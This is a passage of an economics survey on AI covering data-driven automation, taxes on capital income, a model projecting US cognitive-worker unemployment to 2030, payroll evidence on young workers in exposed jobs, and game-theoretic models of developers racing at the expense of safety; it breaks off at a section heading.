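High pay is a reason to automate bottleneck work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) argue in *Data-Driven Automation* that doing the work also makes it possible to automate, because AI needs data about specific tasks and people generate that data by doing them. A self-driving system, for example, learns from recordings of people driving.

In their model, a machine's productivity at task $i$ rises with the data $D_i$ in proportion to $D_i^{\eta}$. The exponent $\eta$ is below 1 if each additional batch of data helps less than the one before. Better machines make a task cheaper, so the economy does more of it, which in turn produces more data. For tasks that machines already do, this works out to

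$$\frac{dD_i}{dt} \propto D_i^{\,\eta\sigma}$$

If $\eta\sigma$ is below 1, tasks with little data catch up, and machines eventually do almost everything. If it is above 1, tasks that start with plenty of data pull further ahead, and automation can stop partway.

Bottlenecks can stop wage growth in the long run, contrary to the usual view. At any given moment, a low σ protects wages because people do the scarce tasks. But it also leads the economy to do more of those tasks, which generates data that helps machines take them over. Wages therefore rise at first and then stagnate. If σ is above $1/\eta$, automation remains incomplete and wages grow without limit.

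Automation still slows in the long run if the capital stock is fixed. The share of tasks done by humans follows a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, if the share fell from 40 to 20 percent in ten years, the next halving might take 20 years and the one after that 40. If investment adds to the capital stock, output grows explosively but wages still stagnate.

Data from one task can also improve AI at others. If these spillovers connect every task to every other, even through long chains, full automation follows whatever the value of σ. But the connections may be weak. Windfall Trust suggests that AI could improve rapidly at a core of tasks that are easy to check, such as coding, while data on messier work accumulates slowly.

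Windfall Trust also points out that the model leaves out the error that remains in real AI systems however much data they have. If the model included that error, more data might never make a machine good enough for some tasks. The newsletter adds that start-ups now make money by producing training data, which suggests that ordinary work doesn't always generate the data developers need. A night shift in a care home produces a rota and some notes, but little record of how a nurse calmed a frightened patient. Employers could record much more, though labour laws might stop them.

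The argument seems strongest for office work, which already happens on computers. It is a good reason not to assume that today's bottleneck jobs will remain human work just because they pay well.

### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to capital, a household's living standard depends mainly on what it owns. In the example with tripled output, a person who owns no capital earns 50 percent more, while a person who lives entirely off capital receives more than five times as much as before. The gap could keep growing, because Trammell and Korinek report that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital.

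Taxes could replace much of the income workers would lose. If output grew tenfold and labour earned nothing, a 6 percent tax on capital income would raise as much as workers earn today. Keeping workers' share of total income at 60 percent would take a 60 percent tax.

How much such a tax would slow growth depends on the model. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so in his model a tax on its owners wouldn't slow growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, people invest less when capital earns less, so a 20 percent tax on the gross return to capital would cut long-run growth under full automation from 18 to 13 percent a year.

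The same tax could hurt workers if it came too early. While people still do tasks that machines can't, their wages rise with the amount of capital. With the tax, wages would fall if more than 13 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year, compared with 18 percent without it. Once machines can do every task, capital no longer affects wages in this model, so the tax would slow growth without lowering wages.

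If land or minerals become the main bottleneck, their owners end up with much of the income. Trammell and Korinek note that if output can't grow without more of a fixed resource, that resource's share of income eventually approaches 100 percent. A tax on land is then especially attractive, because taxing land doesn't reduce the supply of it.

Governments could also protect wages by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace that makes wages grow fastest in the long run. In their 20-year scenario, the government would start to hold automation back in year 14, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. But almost all the output that full automation would have produced would eventually be lost. If the loss were 95 percent, the government could instead allow full automation, tax 5 percent of output, and give people as much income as the entire restricted economy would produce.

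In Farboodi and colleagues' model, firms ignore how their data will help everyone later, so the market doesn't produce the most useful mix of data. When σ is low, a welfare-maximising planner would direct more machines to tasks with little data. That would speed up the automation of the bottlenecks that support wages, so workers without capital might need transfers sooner.

Governments would have to keep making these transfers to people whose work the economy no longer needed. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI, "we would not be missed." A strike would then put little pressure on anyone. One of his proposals, a universal income, depends on each new government's willingness to pay it. His other proposal, treating computing power as a public resource like land or minerals, would give people a claim on the returns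 as owners, which a later government might find harder to take away.

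## Jobs to 2030: one model's projections and the employment record

Models of full automation mostly describe long-run wages, with little on how many people would be out of work in the meantime. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a model to project this unemployment in the United States up to the start of 2030. Charles Jones is a co-author. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, so an AI developer is describing the possible effects of its own product. The paper gives three scenarios without probabilities, and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't say which is most likely.

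### The inputs

The model divides workers into cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales or office jobs and make up 62 percent of American employment, and everyone else, from electricians to cooks. In the model, AI affects only cognitive tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, so the tasks that people still do become more valuable as machines take over others.

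Seven inputs define a scenario. The table gives their values for 2030, and for mid-2026 or normal times where the paper has one.

| Input | Now | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI does or assists the work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
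| Share of AI use that automates work instead of assisting a worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a cognitive worker's job search in other occupations | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of unfilled need that other employers advertise each month | | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The last two inputs are the labour-market frictions. Korinek and colleagues derived the 17 percent from records of unemployed people who found work between 2010 and 2019. Of those who had held cognitive jobs, 19 percent moved to the other group, while 11 percent of that group moved to cognitive jobs. The odds of crossing are 0.23 and 0.12, and their geometric mean is 0.17. The lower values in the other scenarios reflect how hard crossing might be when many people try it at once. The assumption about advertising instead holds unemployment down, because employers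 create openings faster in the extreme scenario.

The estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks comes from records of how people use Claude at work. Diffusion starts at 10 percent, well below the share of firms that use AI, because those firms use it for only some of their work. The starting productivity gains come from field trials and leading firms, and are far below the fivefold gain that Anthropic has estimated from conversations with Claude. All the 2030 values are assumptions.

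### What the scenarios imply

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's work that AI does in 2030: 4, 12 or 30 percent. The effect on TFP then follows from Hulten's theorem, as in Acemoglu's calculation. In the substantial scenario, with labour earning 60 percent of income and a gain of 0.45 in logarithms,

$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$$

or about 3 percent. The modest scenario gives 0.7 percent, roughly what Acemoglu expects over a whole decade.

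| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth, a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
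| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. Growth in the extreme scenario is unprecedented, but only half the rate that defines explosive growth. Peter McCrory, another author, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

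GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms add capital. In the substantial scenario the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would be without AI, which accounts for about five of the eight extra points of GDP. In the extreme scenario it is 56 percent larger.

The model's economy normally has capital worth 3.5 years of output, so the extreme scenario requires extra machines, buildings and computers worth about two years of GDP. The economy would have to add nearly all of that in the three and a half years after mid-2026, by investing an extra sum of more than half of GDP every year. Even the substantial scenario requires about 14 percent of GDP a year. By comparison, the $1.09 trillion that Wachter and Wachter expect the five largest cloud companies to spend in 2027 is about 3 percent of American GDP.

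Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume capital grows faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that AI mostly needs computers, which investors around the world can finance and firms can install within a year or two. In their main version, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. If it grows by only 1 percent, GDP still rises by 6.4 percent in the substantial scenario and 21.3 percent in the extreme one, but the average wage falls by 1.6 percent and 9.2 percent respectively. The claim that AI raises the average wage in all three scenarios therefore depends on capital growing very quickly.

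### Why the two groups' wages move apart

AI doesn't change how productive people are in the other group, but a larger economy needs more of their work. With $\ell_N$ for employment in the other group, $w_N$ for its wage and $Y$ for output, all relative to the path without AI, the demand for these workers is

$$\ell_N = Y \, w_N^{-\sigma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_N = \left(\frac{Y}{\ell_N}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

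In the extreme scenario, output is 32.4 percent higher, but employment in the other group is only about 14.5 percent higher because cognitive workers find it hard to move into it. With σ at 0.5, that group's wage is $(1.324/1.145)^2$, or 1.34, times what it would have been.

AI takes over nearly half of cognitive workers' tasks and creates no new ones for them. If pay and output stayed the same, employers would want about 45 percent fewer cognitive workers. Higher output reduces that drop to about 27 percent, because the remaining cognitive tasks become more valuable too. The 11.5 percent fall in cognitive workers' relative pay reduces it further, to about 22 percent. Those who lose their jobs either find work in the other group or stay unemployed. If everyone could switch occupations freely, the two groups would earn the same wage.

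How much of the damage takes the form of unemployment depends on how quickly pay for cognitive work adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year pay moves halfway towards the level that would keep everyone employed. The table shows the extreme scenario with other speeds of adjustment.

| Part of the pay gap left after a year | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment |
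|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

Economists disagree about the right value. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which points towards the bottom row, but the pay of new hires is much more flexible. In every row, cognitive workers as a group lose a lot.

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose, and the whole increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could restore cognitive workers' income by transferring about 9 percent of GDP to them, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare.

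If AI is less productive, there could be a much smaller economic gain to share. In one variant, AI spreads as it does in the substantial scenario, but almost all of its use automates work, it creates no new tasks, and capital is slow to adjust. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of that gain.

### What the model leaves out

Robots don't improve in the model. This assumption probably makes the projected GDP gains too small, and it may make the other group's wage gains too large, since those wage gains depend on AI not doing that group's tasks. It is also the main reason the projections stop at 2030.

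Unemployment could be worse than the model suggests, because the model leaves out the further job losses that occur when laid-off workers spend less. The model also doesn't separate computing power from other capital, although an office building can't replace a data centre and a shortage of chips could hold AI back even if money were plentiful.

Research feedback is very weak in the model. The share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, so a richer economy spends more on research, but ideas get harder to find and the benefits take decades to build up. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in the extreme scenario than without AI. New ideas don't improve AI in the model, so any self-improvement has to be included in the assumed productivity gain per task. The model therefore can't produce an explosive acceleration through research, and Korinek and colleagues regard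 its research effects as a lower bound.

The model assumes that workers within each group are identical, so it leaves out a good deal of hardship. The cognitive group includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers, so a programmer who retrains as a nurse stays in the same group and faces no barrier. Workers who change group in the model immediately earn their new group's full wage, but in past episodes, displaced workers who found new jobs typically earned 10 to 20 percent less than before.

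### What Americans expect

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also answered questions about how widely people would use AI, whether it would replace or assist workers, how much time it saves, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

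About a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40 percent said AI would never make one. The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. They also expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times.

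The survey didn't ask for forecasts of GDP or unemployment, so Korinek and colleagues estimated both by putting each person's answers into their model. They used the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. The median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

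The match is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. The survey did not cover four of the model's settings, which were given the substantial scenario's values. The question about time savings concerned today's AI, but the model uses the answers for 2030. The list of tasks may also have made AI seem more useful than people find it in their own jobs. Cognitive workers' answers about the list imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work, yet the median cognitive worker expected it to be able to do only 27 percent of their own. With the lower figure, AI would affect 17 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030, less than in the modest scenario.

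Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, lets readers enter their own expectations.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most studies of AI and jobs so far have looked for correlations. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, researchers combine ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records, then check whether exposed occupations are doing worse. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

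Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

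The study finds no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them started out in exposed occupations. If AI had caused the entire gap, and firms had hired nobody else instead, the missing jobs would amount to about 1 percent of employment.

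Firms have mainly cut hiring. They are taking on fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have young workers elsewhere. This fits the substantial scenario quite well. In Korinek and colleagues' model, about 7.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs for unemployment each year even without AI. Employers could therefore cut cognitive employment by 4 percent in three and a half years by not replacing everyone who left. That would hurt people looking for their first job most, though the model doesn't distinguish workers by age.

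The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. Where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Base salaries have hardly diverged between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, but the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which are often a large part of pay in highly exposed jobs.

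### Other explanations for the gap

Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to the study's 2025 version, called the AI explanation "flawed". One alternative is that interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, made firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for estimates of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before the adjustment, and 17.8 points after it. However, the sensitivity estimates mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how higher rates affect office work.

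Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as an explanation in *The Broken Ladder* (2026). Firms may be less willing to hire beginners if they are harder to train remotely, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work.

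When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two studies use different data and define junior workers differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age, so neither result refutes the other. The two explanations may overlap, since firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt AI later.

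Adjusting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only marginally significant. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller figure is the better one. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect.

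Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of 2022, so ChatGPT can't explain that part. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020 and then started losing ground. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies in the United States and Britain find similar effects on young people's hiring beginning in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the decline then continued for more than three years.

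The gap may be this large only among ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. The relative decline from 2022 to 2024 is 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in a national Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. Young people may also have found jobs at smaller firms outside ADP's sample.

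Other evidence is mixed too. Tucker, an economist writing for the Census Bureau, studied government employment records and found fewer young people entering exposed industries. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found only small effects in Danish records. Together, the studies make it likely that something has reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs. AI is plausibly part of the cause, but none of the studies shows how large a part.

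### Telling the scenarios apart

Korinek and colleagues say AI's small effects on the labour market so far could mean that its effects will stay small, as in the modest scenario, or that the economy is at the very beginning of something like the extreme one. Nobody can tell which from data up to mid-2026, because all three scenarios start from the same estimates of what AI affects and how widely people use it, and they diverge mostly after 2027. AI does about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, according to the model's growth curves. At the start of 2028 it would do 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.4 percent in the extreme one.

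The authors name four things to measure: the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of firms using it, the productivity gain per task, and the time a displaced worker takes to find a new job. Surveys and trials already provide rough estimates of the first three. The fourth will stay uncertain until AI has displaced enough people to study. Payroll records could give an earlier warning, because in the extreme scenario employers eventually need to cut cognitive jobs faster than people leave them. Layoffs in exposed occupations would then rise, and employment would begin to fall among experienced workers as well as young ones.

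## The view that competition makes developers take too much risk

The models of growth, wages and jobs described so far leave out the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. Economists who include it usually start with a single decision-maker who weighs faster growth against that risk on everyone's behalf. But several companies and states are competing to build AI, and some game theorists argue that this competition leads developers to accept more risk than they would if they could all agree to be careful.

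### How much danger faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published in 2024, Charles Jones imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Consumption grows at a rate $g$ while the AI runs, but each year there is also a chance $\delta$ that it kills everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

$$\delta \, v(c) \leq g, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

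Here $u(c)$ is the well-being a person gets from consumption $c$, and $u'(c)$ is the well-being added by one more dollar of consumption, so $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, society should start using it only if the annual chance of extinction is below 1.7 percent. At 30 percent growth, the limit is 5 percent.

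As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra consumption, so $v$ rises and society eventually does best to stop. When it should stop depends on $\theta$, the number in the interest-rate formula that measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being if $\theta$ is 1, and half as much as the previous doubling if $\theta$ is 2. The table gives Jones's results for growth of 10 percent and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, in which case society does best to stop when $v$ reaches 10.

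| $\theta$ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

In the model, if the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever the value of $\theta$. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Since nobody can tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk today, the model can't be used to decide whether to go ahead.

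In his second model, society either continues with 2 percent growth or adopts AI and faces the whole risk of extinction at once instead of year by year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In two of the columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| $\theta$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
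|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When $\theta$ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because well-being has a ceiling. With $\theta$ at 2, a person's well-being $u(c)$ is 6 today in Jones's units and can never rise above 7. If the economy would otherwise never grow, people should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction (about 14 percent) to reach that ceiling. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7 percent.

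The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. At the discount rate Jones uses, halving the death rate raises the present value of a life from 50 years to 67. That justifies a risk of up to 25 percent, since a 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain. So in this model, medical progress is a stronger reason than wealth to accept a large risk.

Putting more weight on the future sharpens the contrast. With $\theta$ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they get longer. The 91 percent figure is hard to take as advice because the calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the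 acceptable risk.

People would also disagree about the gamble because their incomes differ. With $\theta$ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent.

### The case for gradual adoption

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the danger is smaller or better understood. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this option for harms short of extinction, such as cyberattacks or disinformation. In their model, society doesn't know whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted the technology can't stop using it. Their example is secondary education, where removing chatbots might be impossible even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

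Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. Let $p$ be the current belief that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ the chance that a sector can't switch back. Output is $Q_O$ with the old technology and $Q_N$ with the new one, and these grow at the rates $g_O$ and $g_N$. If a disaster would do damage worth $d$ times the sector's new output, and $\rho$ is the discount rate, the sector should switch when

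$$Q_N - Q_O > p \lambda \eta \left[ \frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N} \right]$$

The left side is the sector's gain now, and the right side is its expected loss from being unable to go back. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as $p$ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of all sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster happens, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. With growth of 2 percent from the old technology and 2.6 percent from the new one, every sector should have adopted the new technology after about 40 years.

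If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. By the formula above, the first sectors would switch after about 9 years rather than 18, because the new technology pulls ahead faster. But the most dangerous sectors should wait longer, because damages grow along with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also means that delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's value, since more of that value lies in the distant future.

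This result holds only when damages are large. If they are smaller than the output the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the 4 percent discount rate, which is barely above the growth rate. The model doesn't work if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it can't be applied directly to growth of 10 or 30 percent a year.

The case for waiting also assumes that society learns about the dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, they should try it early in a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman point this out themselves and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

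Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost society four times a sector's output but the firm only twice. With the slower-growing technology, the tax that makes the firm account for the rest of the damage would start at 71 percent of the new technology's output. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, and so be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax would delay all firms without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that governments could ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

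### A race with one winner

In that model, firms move too fast even though none of them is trying to beat another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) adds rivalry. Much of the later work on AI races starts from this paper.

In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability $s$, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

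Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, a losing team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity between the teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team with no rivals would choose full safety, because it would gain nothing from moving faster. All of the danger in this model comes from competition, whereas in Jones's model it comes with the technology.

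Suppose two teams have $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, and neither knows how able either team is. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.4, so it has a reason to cut its safety too.

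The cuts stop when a further one would cost as much as it gains. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$. The cut also makes failure more likely by $\varepsilon$, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in $n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\, e s = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e n}$$

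or full safety if this comes to more than 1. In the example $s$ is one half, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose full safety. The teams are worse off even by their own standards, yet neither can gain by becoming safer alone.

Under the formula, a race is also more dangerous when there are more teams, because each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it probably won't be the first to build. More enmity adds to the danger by making losing worse. A larger $\mu$ reduces the danger, because differences in ability then matter more than any lead a team can gain by skimping on safety.

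### What the teams know about each other

Teams behave differently if they know how able they are. If each knows only its own ability, a weak team cuts safety to make up for its weakness, and a strong one can afford to be careful. A team with ability $x$ chooses

$$s = \frac{x}{e(n-1) + 1}$$

or full safety if this is above 1. In the two-team example, that is half its ability. The more able team wins, with an average ability of two thirds, so average safety is one third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

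If everyone's ability is public, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it stays behind, it gets $(1-e)s$. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as

$$s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this. With a lead of 0.2 and $e$ at 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4.

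The table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible abilities.

| Teams | $\mu$ | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The race is always at least as safe when nobody knows any team's ability as when teams know only their own or everyone's. A weak team that knows its own ability is tempted to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close is under pressure to skimp on safety. When teams know only their own ability, extra rivals can make the race safer. With $\mu$ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with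 five, because a team wins by gambling only if all the others are weak too.

This is weak support for secrecy between developers. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The model also has each team choose its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a game where two firms can react to each other over time, and find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

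Enmity seems easier to change than the number of teams or the importance of ability. Governments and companies could lower it by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a promise to share the prize also lowers enmity. Suppose two teams with full enmity each promise half of any winnings to causes they value as much as their own profit. Each then has half as much to lose by coming second, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. In the example where nobody knows any team's ability, this cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

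Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. But they show that the danger can be far above what a careful society would accept. With $\theta$ at 2, Jones's single decision-maker would accept a 5 percent risk for faster growth alone, and nothing in the race keeps the danger near that level.

### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model safety as competing with speed for each firm's limited resources, such as staff and computing power. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

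In this model, competition adds danger even if the industry's total resources stay the same. When more firms share those resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does. Worries about an AI race often assume instead that competition adds danger by bringing more money and talent into the field.

One result is that firms can expect to gain from AGI's arrival only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. With more firms than that, they all race even though they can expect to lose.

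A simplified example shows how this can be an equilibrium. Ten equal firms are racing for a prize worth 100. There is a 20 percent chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster, which would cost every firm 50, including any that had dropped out. Each firm's expected payoff is

$$0.8 \times \frac{100}{10} - 0.2 \times 50 = 8 - 10 = -2$$

A firm that quits gives up its chance at the prize, worth 8, but is still exposed to the disaster, so its expected payoff is −10. Because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way, staying in is better than quitting, although every firm would prefer that nobody raced. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate".

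With fewer than eight firms in this example, each has a better chance of winning, so the expected payoff is positive. If the danger also rises with the number of firms, as in the full model, it takes fewer firms to make the payoff negative.

The example assumes that one firm's exit hardly changes the chance of disaster. Quitting would be the better choice if it cut that chance from 20 percent to below 4 percent. One of ten equal firms probably can't do that, but a dominant developer might.

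*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of when firms should invest. It calls the range of conditions in which firms race despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and argues that well-designed liability could deter them. In the ten-firm example, a penalty that only the firm responsible for a disaster had to pay would affect a firm's decision, because the firm could avoid the penalty by quitting. But the penalty would have to exceed 400, four times the prize, and a court couldn't collect it after an extinction. To work, it would have to cost the firm something in advance, for example through compulsory insurance.

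### Why racing firms might ask for rules

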